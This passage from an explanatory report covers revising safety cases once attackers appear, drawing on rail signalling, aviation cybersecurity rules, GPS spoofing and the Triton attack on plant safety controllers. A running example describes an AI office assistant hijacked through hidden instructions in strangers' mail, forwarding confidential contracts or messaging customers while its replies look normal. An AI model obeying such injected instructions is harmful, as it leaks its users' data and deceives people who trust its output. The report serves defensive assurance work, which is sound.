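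Repair could also be very disruptive. The team estimated that a fatal physical attack would disrupt part of the network for about a week. If a cyberattack exposed a weakness shared by much of the signalling, operators would have to check all equipment of that type, restrict services on vulnerable lines, and update and revalidate the systems. In the worst case, this could disrupt trains nationwide for several weeks. Much of this work is re-assurance, which is better done before an accident.

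Finally, the team assessed the equipment that suppliers were developing for trains. It held workshops with each supplier's experts, and the security firm MWR InfoSecurity tested the equipment, including the assumption that its internal networks were closed. The train owners wrote the recommendations into their contracts, and the manufacturers were willing to change their designs because development was still under way. The team notes that owners of older equipment cannot always add security features. It did not publish its detailed findings, because they would reveal weaknesses, so outsiders cannot judge how many problems the method found or missed. It advises revisiting risk assessments regularly, since "security decays faster than safety". A rail code of practice from the UK's National Protective Security Authority now sets out principles and specific actions for safety work that takes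 security into account.

### One argument or two

An owner who adds security claims to a safety case must decide how closely the safety and security teams should work together. Braband (2017), an engineer at Siemens, proposed keeping security and safety requirements, and their certification, as separate as possible in railway automation. One attraction of separation is speed, since several major security patches can appear before a combined analysis is finished, as Johnson and Kelly (2019) note in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*.

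Johnson and Kelly prefer a middle course, in which the two teams do their own analyses but exchange information about risk at agreed "synchronisation points". Security teams are often too small to attend every safety meeting. They may also have good reasons not to share the openness that safety engineers value, since attackers can use a transparent safety argument to find a system's weaknesses. Complete separation would be a mistake, however, because the teams may discover conflicts only when changes have become expensive.

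The Safety Critical Systems Club, a UK association of safety engineers, adopted this framework in its 2025 guidance, *Security Informed Safety*. The guidance is meant to help engineers structure a joint argument, because earlier documents offered principles but little advice on how to build one. It covers a system from concept to disposal, so that engineers can add new information about attacks to the safety case after approval.

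There is still little evidence on how well this works. In a thesis, Johnson evaluated the framework only partially, through case studies, and found "some utility" in it. In 2025, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* was still writing its guidance on judging combined risks. In November that year, the UK government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) said there had been no model examples of tools or practices for combining safety and human factors work with its approach to secure design.

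### A tracing test

Whichever arrangement the owner chooses, somebody has to find the parts of the old case that depend on the benign-input assumption. Kelly and McDermid offer a basis for this in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. They divide the work into a damage phase, which finds what a change has affected, and a recovery phase, which repairs it. A repair may damage something else, so the owner may have to repeat both phases several times. They draw the safety case as a diagram of linked claims, evidence and context, put a cross on whatever the change challenges, and follow the links to see what depends on it.

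A safety case can fail because of a change outside the equipment. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety case assumes that drivers will respond to it, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. The argument then fails even though the buzzer still works. The arrival of attackers can likewise invalidate the safety argument for a system that nobody has modified.

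The procedure can be adapted to attackers by asking whether each part of the case would still hold if someone who knew about it were choosing the inputs to make it fail. The owner first lists every claim, inference and item of evidence, and records who or what chose the inputs for each test. This may take some investigation, because safety cases often leave assumptions unstated. A guide from the standards body BSI (2025) can help, since it lists assumptions that people make before and during a system's life and is also intended for assessing existing assurance cases.

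The owner then marks everything that uses the benign-input assumption, follows the links upwards, and sorts each part into one of three groups:

- It stands if it remains true, and does its job in the argument, whoever chooses the inputs.
- It needs extension if it is sound as far as it goes but now has to cover more, so that it needs further claims or evidence.
- It falls if it no longer supports what depends on it.

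A claim that needs all of its supports is unproven once one is lost, but a claim that needs only one of two supports may still stand. The owner must also check any argument that two protections fail independently. In *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, Thomas (2015) rejects that assumption wherever there is a credible threat of cyberattack.

To apply the test to the office assistant, suppose the company's full safety case also relies on file permissions, staff checking the assistant's work, a short training course, and repeating the tests whenever the model changes.

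| Part of the case | Type | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is acceptably safe for staff to use on company documents | Claim | Needs extension | It must cover strangers' mail and state the expected attackers |
| The assistant took no harmful actions in 10,000 tests | Evidence | Stands | It is still an accurate record for colleagues' documents |
| Documents in use will resemble the tested ones | Inference | Falls | Outsiders can write mail to exploit the assistant |
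| The assistant can open only files that its user may open | Claim | Stands | The file server enforces this whatever the assistant reads |
| Staff read the replies, so they will catch harmful mistakes | Inference | Falls | An attacker can make the reply look normal |
| Staff know how to use the assistant safely | Claim | Needs extension | The course must cover hidden instructions |
| Tests after each model change will keep the assistant safe | Claim | Needs extension | Attacks can improve while the model stays the same |

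The test results and the file permissions remain valid, but the two inferences about how people behave do not. The top claim is therefore unsupported for mail from strangers, whether the company patches the safety case or rebuilds it. Even the parts that remain valid may give limited protection. For example, the file permissions do not stop the assistant from forwarding last quarter's contracts if its user is allowed to open them.

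The tracing test also marks only claims that are already in the safety case, so the company should compare its case with the three claims that Bloomfield and colleagues had to add. The case has no claims about detecting malicious mail, keeping documents confidential or preventing attacks on others, although a hijacked assistant could send convincing messages to customers from an employee's address.

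Software can do only part of the work of updating a safety case. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020. None of the 26 specifically addresses a change in the operating environment, the category that best fits the arrival of attackers. By their assessment, 17 can flag parts of the case that a change has not affected. Such a false alarm is safer than a missed dependency, because it leads to an extra review rather than a gap in the case. But an owner who accepts every alarm may redo the whole case unnecessarily. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording and justifying how much of the case to revise.

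### Limiting how far a change spreads

A modular safety case makes tracing easier by dividing the argument into parts, usually one for each component. Each part has a contract, which states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about everything else. If component $i$ has assumptions $A_i$ and guarantees $G_i$, its part of the case has to show that

$$A_i \Rightarrow G_i.$$

The owner also has to show that the other components and the environment satisfy $A_i$. When attackers appear, the owner looks for contracts whose assumptions no longer hold. If a component can still meet its guarantee under the new conditions, the parts of the case that rely only on that guarantee do not have to change.

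*Investigation into a Layered Approach to Architecting Security-Informed Safety Cases* (Netkachova, Müller and colleagues, 2015) studies a gateway that controls messages between two groups of aircraft applications with different security levels, a design suited to this method. The gateway's operating system keeps programs in isolated partitions and allows only specified communication between them. Each partition has its own policy, such as filtering one type of traffic or recording events. The paper divides the argument into layers for requirements and policies, architecture, and implementation. If somebody found a new attack on one filter, engineers could start with that partition and check whether the gateway could still meet its overall guarantee. If it could, they would not have to reopen the case for every application behind it.

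This guarantee depends on the partitions staying separate under attack, and on the people who manage them. Misplaced trust in the gateway's administrator could lead to loss of service and corrupted data, and Netkachova and colleagues rate these consequences as high. The guarantee may also have to change with circumstances. Under a severe threat, the gateway might isolate the most safety-critical applications, while in an emergency the pilots might need messages that it would normally block. The safety cases for those applications must then allow for both situations.

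To limit the effects of an attack, a contract must also be worded so that its guarantee holds for every input the attacker could choose. Jaradat, Punnekkat and Bate propose deriving contracts through sensitivity analysis, which examines how much a result changes when its inputs change. Cârlan and colleagues describe a related method that treats every change to a system as a change in the failure rates of hardware components. This works for parts that wear out, but a failure that an attacker can trigger at will has no stable rate.

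For example, the company could put the assistant's e-mail function in a separate program that sends messages only to addresses the user has approved. Let $T$ be the set of approved addresses, $S$ the set of messages an attacker could write, and $r(x)$ the address to which the program sends anything after the assistant has read message $x$. The guarantee is

$$r(x) \in T \quad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

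The company can check from the program's code that it sends mail only to addresses on the approved list, without predicting what the language model will do. If that guarantee holds and attackers cannot change the list, a new prompt injection technique does not affect the claim that the assistant sends mail only to approved addresses. The technique could still affect the assistant's summaries, so the company needs a separate argument for those.

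## How aviation adds intentional interference to aircraft already certified

Airliners often stay in service for decades, so they can face threats their designers did not consider. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate lists the certification basis, which is the rules the manufacturer has shown the aircraft meets. For the Boeing 757-200, most of these rules come from the December 1978 version of part 25, the US standards for large aeroplanes.

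A company that wants to make a major change to another manufacturer's aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. If the change has a novel feature that the rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra rules for that design. The FAA has written special conditions for the 757-200 that cover both accidental and deliberate interference with the electronics.

### Accidental and deliberate interference with the Boeing 757

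In August 2006, the cargo airline ABX Air applied to install flat-panel displays in 757-200s. The displays perform functions whose failure could prevent a safe flight and landing, and strong radio signals can upset such electronics. Part 25 had no specific rule for this interference, so the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) required the displays to keep working in high-intensity radiated fields, which come from radio, radar, television and satellite transmitters.

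ABX could show this in two ways. It could expose the equipment and wiring, without the shielding of the aircraft's body, to at least 100 volts per metre at frequencies from 10 kHz to 18 GHz. Or it could show that the aircraft withstands specified outside field strengths, with peaks of up to 3,000 volts per metre at some frequencies. The FAA based these levels on surveys of existing transmitters, which is reasonable because radar operators don't adjust their frequencies to exploit an aircraft's weak points.

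The same tests also give some protection against a person who does look for the weak point. In open space, a transmitter with power $P$ watts and antenna gain $G$ produces a field at distance $d$ metres of about

$$E = \frac{\sqrt{30\,P\,G}}{d} \ \text{volts per metre}.$$

If an attacker transmits 1,000 watts through an antenna that concentrates the power a hundredfold, the field strength $E$ at a distance of $d$ metres is about $1{,}732/d$ volts per metre, which exceeds 100 volts per metre only within about 17 metres. Beyond that, the field would be weaker than the test level at any frequency in the range. The test evidence therefore remains useful whoever is transmitting, although an attacker might have a stronger transmitter or use a pulse pattern that the tests did not include.

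Distance does not protect an aircraft against an attack through a computer network. Aviation regulators call such an attack an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. The FAA's proposed rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), defines it as an event in which human action could affect the aircraft by accessing, using or disrupting its information or system interfaces without authorisation. The definition includes malware but excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming.

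In March 2025, Honeywell applied to install a digital system in the 757-200 that would link its "previously isolated electronic assets" to outside networks, such as the internet, satellite services and pilots' tablet computers. The FAA was concerned about viruses, user errors and sabotage. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), which took effect on 1 June, contain three requirements:

1. Honeywell must protect the aircraft's electronic systems from access by unauthorised sources outside the aircraft, including access that maintenance work might make possible.
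2. It must identify and assess security threats, and put effective protection in place against all adverse effects on safety, functionality and continued airworthiness (the aircraft's fitness to fly throughout its service life).
3. It must establish procedures that let the operator keep the aircraft airworthy, including after later modifications that could affect the approved security protections.

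| | Radio fields | Unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | ABX Air | Honeywell |
| Modification | Flat-panel displays | Links to outside networks |
| Source of interference | Ordinary transmitters | Intruders, malware and user errors |
| Required protection | Set field strengths | "Effective" protection, with no figure |
| Duties after approval | None in the conditions | Procedures for operators |

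The FAA in effect kept the 757 approval's top claim, a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards, and added a security argument for the new links. The evidence about the wings, engines and handling still applies. Other 757-200s keep their approvals without a security assessment, because the conditions apply only to Honeywell and its modification. The conditions also cover only access from outside the aircraft, so they do not address a passenger who attacks from a cabin seat.

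The special conditions don't specify how effective the protection must be. According to *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, the FAA typically puts technical detail in a separate document on how to comply.

### The Boeing 787 as the model

The FAA first dealt with this problem when Boeing was developing the 787. Boeing had designed the aircraft with connected networks for flight control and navigation, airline business, and passenger entertainment and internet access. On existing aircraft, the flight control and airline networks had been isolated from the outside. In December 2007, the FAA (2007) required Boeing to protect both networks from unauthorised sources outside the aircraft, assess the threats, and reduce the risks. Separate conditions covered access from the passenger network. The first two requirements for the 757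 closely follow this wording, and the third, on procedures for operators, was added.

Airbus's comments on the draft raised problems that apply to most attempts to add security to a safety approval. Airbus objected that a duty to "ensure" protection could mean allowing no vulnerabilities. It argued that threats change too quickly for anyone to show that an aircraft will have none throughout its life, and that the only sure solution would be to have no link with the outside world. The FAA replied that Boeing had to reduce vulnerabilities to a level appropriate to the risk, and that it might have to judge any that remained case by case.

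Airbus also asked which attackers and which links the applicant had to consider. It gave the example of ACARS, a system for sending messages between aircraft and the ground, which had no security requirements. The FAA said applicants should evaluate every link from an external source, but it did not set out a standard threat model.

The hardest question was when a risk counts as sufficiently reduced. In ordinary safety work, engineers grade failures by their effects and require worse failures to be rarer. Airbus noticed that the draft described effects much like those of a "major" failure, which is usually limited to a probability of $10^{-5}$ per flight hour. A reader might conclude that the same limit applied to attacks, although an attack could have worse effects and manufacturers can't control how often people attempt one. The FAA agreed that applicants should analyse the threats, and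 the final conditions contain neither the draft's description nor a probability.

### How engineers assess an attack

The industry later developed the general guidance that Airbus had asked for. RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish it jointly, so each document has two numbers. DO-326A/ED-202A describes the process, DO-356A/ED-203A the methods, and DO-355/ED-204 the work needed once the aircraft is in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts all three as a way to comply with its rules in its guidance AMC 20-42, issued in *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020). Applicants may use another method if EASA agrees.

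Suppose that a modification lets an airline send new navigation databases to a parked 757 over a wireless link. The assessment would then go roughly as follows:

1. The engineers define the scope. They describe the security environment, including the airline's servers and maintenance staff and how far to trust each, and list the assets that need protection, such as the database and the software that loads it.
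2. They trace the attack paths and work out the threat conditions, meaning the effects that successful attacks would have on the aircraft. For example, an intruder on the airline's server could move a waypoint, and the aircraft might then fly towards high ground.
3. They assess the risk by combining the severity of each threat condition with the difficulty of the attack, taking existing protections into account. The pilots might notice the wrong waypoint, for instance.
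4. If the risk is unacceptable, they add protection, such as a digital signature that lets the aircraft reject any altered file. They then repeat the assessment until all the remaining risks are acceptable.
5. They gather assurance that the protection works, through analysis, robustness tests, inspections and reviews. When necessary, testers also attack the system as an adversary would.
6. They write instructions for keeping the protection effective in service, for example by managing the signature keys and monitoring for attacks.

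Manufacturers can also assign a security assurance level to a protective measure, and a company that installs the equipment can rely on that level in its own assessment.

The process uses the difficulty of an attack in place of the probability of a failure. This avoids inventing a rate of database tampering, but it makes the result depend more on judgement. EASA does not set one limit for all aircraft. It notes that a threat condition with a major effect might be unacceptable for a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat, but acceptable for a large helicopter.

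An attack can also become easier after approval, which makes the last step especially important. EASA expects operators to report security incidents to the designer, and expects the designer to consider whether an attack caused a reported fault. The designer should also assess threats that earlier assessments did not foresee, and tell operators and the authority if a threat is unacceptable. A safety case based on AMC 20-42 therefore includes a plan for revising it, which the office assistant's safety case lacked.

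In the United States, the FAA reviews the applicant's risk assessment, approves the test plans, and checks the results from a prototype aircraft. If the protection depends on action by the airline, the airline must also run a network security programme. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) that this system matched all the key practices for reducing risk. However, GAO drew those practices partly from DO-326A, which the FAA already accepts, so the match is weaker evidence that the system is sound. GAO also notes that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronics that operate an aircraft, which is reassuring but leaves little experience of how well the protections work against a capable attacker.

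### From special conditions to general rules

Special conditions are quick to apply to one aircraft but inefficient when every new design needs them. The FAA issued 68 for cybersecurity from 2013 to 2022, and estimates that each one takes about 170 staff hours and costs the agency $13,498. Issuing them separately for each project can also produce different requirements for similar aircraft.

An international working group of government and industry experts unanimously recommended general rules in 2016. EASA adopted them in *Aircraft cybersecurity* (2020), and they took effect in January 2021. They cover large aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, with related guidance for small aeroplanes.

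The FAA proposed its own version in August 2024. A new section in part 25, 25.1319, would require applicants to identify and assess the security risks from all intentional unauthorised electronic interactions, reduce them as necessary, and give operators instructions for maintaining the protections. Similar rules would cover engines and propellers. The FAA left out small aeroplanes and helicopters because it considers their existing rules sufficient.

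The proposal surprised few people in the industry. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, quotes one participant as saying that most manufacturers took part when the group wrote the draft. The FAA expects no significant impact on applicants, because the rule would mostly turn current practice into regulation. The agency had not sent a final version to the White House budget office for approval by 1 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News, and GAO still described the rule as a proposal in July. Because the rule was not final, Honeywell's modification needed its own special conditions almost two years after the FAA proposed the rule, which would have made most of them unnecessary.

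Even a final rule would apply only when somebody seeks approval for a new design or a change to an existing one, so airlines would not have to reassess every aircraft they own.

### When a modification reopens the old approval

The US changed-product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines how much of an aircraft's old approval the FAA reassesses when a company modifies the aircraft. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force when the company applies for approval of the change. The company may use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, for areas the change does not affect, or where meeting the newer rules would be impractical or add little to safety.

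A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. This last condition is similar to the problem of re-assurance. If engineers approved a navigation computer on the assumption that outsiders could not reach it, connecting it to the internet removes part of the basis for that approval.

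Classifying a change as significant only helps if the newer rules cover the problem. EASA's current standards in Europe include security. The latest version of the FAA's part 25 would not have given Honeywell a security standard to meet, so the FAA had to write special conditions whether or not the modification was significant. Its notice for the 757 does not say whether it was.

A separate rule, 14 CFR 21.19, covers aviation's version of a rebuild. A company must apply for a new type certificate if its change is so extensive that the FAA has to investigate almost the whole aircraft again. The rule refers to changes in design, power, thrust or weight. A new network link would rarely be extensive enough, because most of the evidence about the aircraft would remain valid.

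EASA's guidance now classifies a change as major if it could allow unauthorised electronic access, even if the original certification did not consider security. Engineers have to find out which parts of the aircraft a change affects, and in 2022 the US Aerospace Industries Association found that the standard method was poorly suited to this work. Its *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report* compares DO-326A with the way engineers analyse other changes.

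Engineers normally start with the change itself, identify other areas it might affect, and use the relative risk to decide how much work to do. Under DO-326A, they start instead with the severity of the threat conditions for the system being changed. These conditions are on file for recent aircraft, but an older aircraft may never have had a security assessment. The company making the change may then have to do a much larger assessment, which can extend to other systems that an attack could spread to or from.

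Whoever first wants to modify the aircraft bears the cost of the missing security work. A company that installs a small wireless device in a 757 might have to analyse systems that Boeing designed in the 1970s, possibly without the design data. The cost could discourage useful modifications, including ones that improve security. But a narrow analysis could miss an attack path through an old system that nobody has examined.

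RTCA and EUROCAE agreed to revise the standard, as DO-326B, based on AIA's recommendations. The revision was meant to make the security analysis compatible with the analysis of other changes, and to match the work to the nature and size of the change. AIA also wanted it to suit aircraft that had never had a security assessment. Analysts using the revised method would still have to make some judgements about the old systems, because nobody has worked out the threat conditions for them.

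### When the threat changes and the aircraft does not

The changed-product rule applies only when somebody proposes a change, so it doesn't apply when attackers become more capable but an airline leaves its aircraft alone. In that case, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service.

Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive* (2025), issued in January 2025 under the heading "Unsecured maintenance ports", gave owners of Bombardier's Global business jets six months to fit locks to certain network connections so that unapproved people could not plug into them. The FAA sent a similar order to known US owners in July 2025 and made it binding on everyone in February 2026. The National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports that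 the FAA order affects 1,313 US aircraft at an estimated $887 each, or about $1.2 million in total, with a deadline of 4 September 2026.

The locks restrict who can reach the network without changing the software behind the ports. They are cheap and easy to inspect, and they do not require engineers to reopen the safety case for the avionics. They do not help if an attacker has a key or finds another way in. The repair also became compulsory long after Bombardier published instructions for fitting the locks in July 2022.

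The FAA's directive shows how a regulator can impose a security repair on a whole fleet, but it is not a clear example of a response to a new threat. The FAA attributes it to "discrepancies in the locking features", which suggests a fault in the aircraft's protection rather than a newly discovered attack. A directive is harder to justify when the equipment works as its designers intended and only the behaviour of outsiders has changed.

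Regulators have accepted that argument for accidental interference. Many aircraft measure their height above the ground with radio altimeters, which new 5G phone networks might disturb even though the altimeters themselves have not changed. AAAE's *Regulatory Alert* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FAA required owners of existing aircraft with these altimeters to upgrade or replace them. Airlines have until the end of 2030, and other owners until October 2034.

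Satellite navigation has a similar problem with deliberate interference. A GPS receiver estimates its distance from each satellite from the time the signal takes to arrive. Let $x$ be the receiver's position, $s_i$ the position of satellite $i$, $c$ the speed of light, and $b$ the error of the receiver's clock. Ignoring small errors, the measured distance is

$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b.$$

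The receiver solves for four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock, so it needs at least four satellites. Aircraft receivers use any extra satellites as a check. If one satellite develops a fault, its measurement will not fit the others and the receiver can reject it.

Spoofing means sending a receiver false signals that look genuine. The format of civil GPS signals is public, and the designers did not include authentication, so a receiver cannot verify who sent them. A spoofer who wants the aircraft to appear at a false position $x'$ transmits signals that produce

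$$\rho'_i = \lVert x' - s_i \rVert + c\,b'$$

for every satellite, where $b'$ is a clock error of the spoofer's choosing. If the receiver locks on to these signals, it calculates $x'$ and finds that all the measurements agree. The check works well against a single faulty satellite but fails when one person controls all the signals. It relies on the benign-input assumption in much the same way as a claim that two safeguards fail independently.

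GPS spoofing became a regular problem for airlines flying near conflict zones in about 2023, long after regulators had approved most of the receivers in use. Crews can compare the GPS position with ground beacons or with inertial navigation, which measures the aircraft's motion without an outside signal. These checks are compensating measures for a receiver that cannot authenticate its signals. They help only if the crew notices the problem and the other systems have not already used the false position to correct themselves.

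It is also unclear how far the rules on electronic attack cover this threat. The FAA's definition excludes jamming, which blocks a signal. But the FAA's 2024 proposal lists GPS data as a possible source of vulnerabilities, so spoofing, which feeds the aircraft false data, may fall within the definition. An attacker can easily switch between jamming and spoofing, or jam a receiver until it loses the real signal and then spoof it.

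A second GAO report, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats to US airspace and international routes but had not finished assessing the risks and possible countermeasures. The FAA also had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time.

GAO found similar weaknesses in the applications that pilots and controllers use to exchange text messages. These applications have limited authentication and encryption, so an attacker could send an aircraft a false message cancelling its clearance. Airbus had raised this kind of link with the FAA in 2007. Adding authentication is difficult because both ends of a link must support it, so an airline cannot secure the messages by changing only its own aircraft.

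### Machine learning in aircraft

The US engineering body SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for aviation products that use machine learning. Following a development standard would not remove the need for a security assessment, because AMC 20-42 applies to information systems whose failure under attack could create an unacceptable safety risk, however they were developed.

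Adversarial examples might still fall partly outside both safety and security work. Suppose a landing aid uses a camera and a trained model to recognise runway markings. Altering the images between the camera and the model would clearly be an unauthorised electronic interaction. But someone could also paint a pattern on the runway that makes the model misjudge the aircraft's position, without touching its electronics. EASA excludes physical attacks from its security rules.

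Ordinary safety tests on worn paint and snow would not cover such a pattern either, so the developer would need to include painted patterns in the threat model and test against them, even if the security rules did not require it.

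## How industrial plants protect control equipment that cannot be changed

Refineries, factories and power networks also keep equipment for decades, and they often cannot modify it to resist attack. The usual reasons, according to *Securing The Forgotten Link* (Kaniewski, Lohmiller et al., 2025), are that replacing an old device is expensive and that adding security features to it may require a complex new certification. Owners instead rely on compensating measures, which are protections placed around a component that cannot provide the required security itself.

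A fix removes a weakness. A compensating measure leaves the weakness in place but makes it harder to exploit, or makes an attack easier to notice. If a controller obeys anyone who sends it a command, a fix would make it check who sent the command, while a locked cabinet and a separate network would be compensating measures. The difference matters to the safety case because the weakness becomes exploitable again as soon as somebody leaves the cabinet open or connects the networks. (Filters around an AI model are compensating measures in the same sense.)

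### The Triton attack

Many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller that shuts the plant down when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

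The German testing company TÜV Rheinland (2006) had certified version 10.2.1 of the Tricon for uses up to safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3) under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. At SIL 3, a rarely needed safety function should fail less than once per 1,000 times it is needed. Triton could attack versions 10.0 to 10.4, according to *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a report by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

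The certification covered accidental failure thoroughly. The manufacturer calculated failure rates from the controller's parts and inserted faults to see how it responded, and TÜV Rheinland checked the results and witnessed some of the tests. The certificate lists standards for functional safety, electromagnetic interference, furnaces and fire alarms, but none for security.

The Tricon has three channels that vote on each result, so it keeps working if one channel fails. Let $q$ be the probability that a given channel has failed when the plant needs it, and $\beta$ the share of failures that affect all three channels at once. The vote goes wrong if at least two channels have failed, so the probability that the whole system fails is roughly

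$$3q^2 + \beta q.$$

The manufacturer's calculation used a $\beta$ of 1%. If $q$ is, say, 0.1%, the system fails about 0.0013% of the time, or 77 times less often than a single channel.

All three channels run the same program, so an attacker who can change it changes what all of them do. In effect, $\beta$ becomes 100% and the redundancy adds no protection.

The attackers moved through the company's office and control networks to the safety system. CISA found that the protocol for programming the Tricon did not require authentication or encryption, although owners could restrict which computers connected. According to the FBI, Triton gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system.

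The plant escaped damage because bugs in the malware led several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, attribute the detection to the Tricon's checks between its redundant channels. The redundancy helped only because the malware had bugs.

Safety systems do not control the process, so disabling one causes harm only if something else also goes wrong (US analysis quoted in Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2017). An attacker who also reaches the process controls can cause that second failure.

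Schneider Electric advertises that the Tricon has run for more than a billion hours without failing when needed. The Triton attack does not contradict this record, because the plant did shut down. But the record, like the office assistant's 10,000 clean runs, comes almost entirely from ordinary use.

Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in version 11.3, released in June 2018. The trade publication Fierce Electronics describes this version as the first safety system for the process industries with both safety and security certificates. In 2022 the FBI warned that plants were still using older versions that were vulnerable to a similar attack. It recommended compensating measures that suit most safety systems, including isolating networks, locking cabinets, scanning USB drives, and setting an alarm to sound whenever someone switches a controller to programming mode.

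Much of this advice predated the attack. Schneider Electric responded to the attack by referring customers to its installation guides, which already called for isolated networks and locked cabinets. A plant can thus have manuals that describe suitable measures without having put those measures into practice.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, gives owners a systematic way to choose these measures. Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* (2024), a guide from a company that sells network equipment, summarises the method. The owner assesses the risks and divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements. Zones may communicate only through defined channels called conduits. The owner then chooses a target security level for each zone:

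| Level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 0 | No specific protection needed |
| 1 | Casual or accidental events |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by people with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attack by people with sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialised skills and moderate motivation |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

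Security levels 2 to 4 each describe an attacker, so together they amount to a rough threat model. They are not comparable with safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail.

The owner can set a different target for each of seven basic requirements, which include identifying users, controlling what they may do, and restricting the flow of data. Let $\text{SL-T}_k(z)$ be the target for requirement $k$ in zone $z$, and $\text{SL-A}_k(z)$ the level that the finished zone achieves. The zone is adequate if

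$$\text{SL-A}_k(z) \ge \text{SL-T}_k(z) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, 7.$$

The zone has to meet all seven targets, so excellent encryption does not make up for poor control over users. But the targets apply to the zone as a whole, so a device may fall short of them if compensating measures cover the gap. This makes the standard usable in an old plant, where many devices would fail on their own.

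### A controller that obeys everyone

Suppose a refinery has a 20-year-old safety controller that accepts any programming command it receives. The head office wants to see the controller's pressure readings. The engineers set a target of level 3 for control over users, which the controller cannot meet, and protect it as follows:

1. They put the controller, its sensors and the computer used to program it in one zone, and remove all network connections to the outside.
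2. They install a one-way link to the head office as the only conduit. Such links often use a light transmitter at the plant and a receiver at the other end, so no signal can travel back.
3. They lock the room, record who has keys, and scan every USB drive before anyone uses it inside.
4. They check that the safety functions still work, then test whether the zone achieves level 3.

The safety case needs to show that the controller executes only authorised commands. Let $M$ be all the commands that anyone might send, and $R$ the commands that actually reach the controller. A modern controller could support a claim about the device:

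$$\text{for every } m \in M: \quad \text{the controller executes } m \;\Rightarrow\; m \text{ is authorised}.$$

The refinery has to replace it with a claim about the zone:

$$\text{for every } m \in R: \quad m \text{ is authorised}.$$

The controller can execute only commands that reach it, so either claim is enough, but the evidence for each is different. The manufacturer can test a device once for all its customers, but only the refinery can show that its one-way link is the sole connection and that its staff control the keys. The zone claim also becomes false if a contractor brings in an infected laptop, even though the controller has not changed.

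Owners of newer equipment may have to make a claim about the whole system too. A later TÜV Rheinland security certificate for a Triconex system lists a certified network switch as a mandatory component, so an owner cannot rely on the certificate without the switch.

### The cable behind the gateway

A one-way link blocks legitimate commands as well as hostile ones. If operators need to control equipment remotely, they can put a security gateway in front of it. The gateway checks who is communicating and encrypts traffic on the network side, but the cable between the gateway and the old device remains unprotected. Someone who reaches that cable could unplug the device and connect a laptop that sends false readings.

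Kaniewski and colleagues compare 11 measures for protecting this cable without modifying the device. Four are physical, such as seals and cable locks, six are technical checks by the gateway, and the last is regular inspection by staff. The owner lists the conditions at the site and the security objectives, rules out unsuitable measures, and chooses the smallest combination that meets the objectives. They apply the method to two cases:

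| | Electricity outstation | Factory vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the controller | Outdoor cabinet that staff seldom visit | Driverless vehicle inside a factory |
| Main constraint | Nobody is there to inspect seals | Extra network traffic could disturb real-time control |
| Chosen measures | Cabinet, sensor that detects opening, address filter, identity requests | Address filter, alarm for a disconnected cable, packet-number monitoring |

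The two combinations share only the address filter, which blocks traffic from any network address other than the controller's. An attacker can copy an address, so each case needs another check. At the outstation, the gateway regularly requests details from the controller, such as its product code. On the vehicle, the gateway monitors the identification numbers on the controller's data packets, and an impostor would have to imitate those numbers.

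Neither combination can directly stop an attacker who hides a device in the cable and alters messages as they pass, because the real controller is still connected and answers identity requests correctly. The owner has to detect the physical tampering through the cabinet sensor or the cable alarm. Reliable protection would need cryptography, which the old controllers lack.

Kaniewski and colleagues rated the measures by judgement, without testing them against attacks, because they considered real incidents too sporadic to be a basis for comparison. They also assumed that the gateway was intact and blocked all remote attacks. Their method therefore gives an owner a documented reason for choosing certain measures, but a safety case would also need evidence that those measures work at the site.

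### Certified products with basic weaknesses

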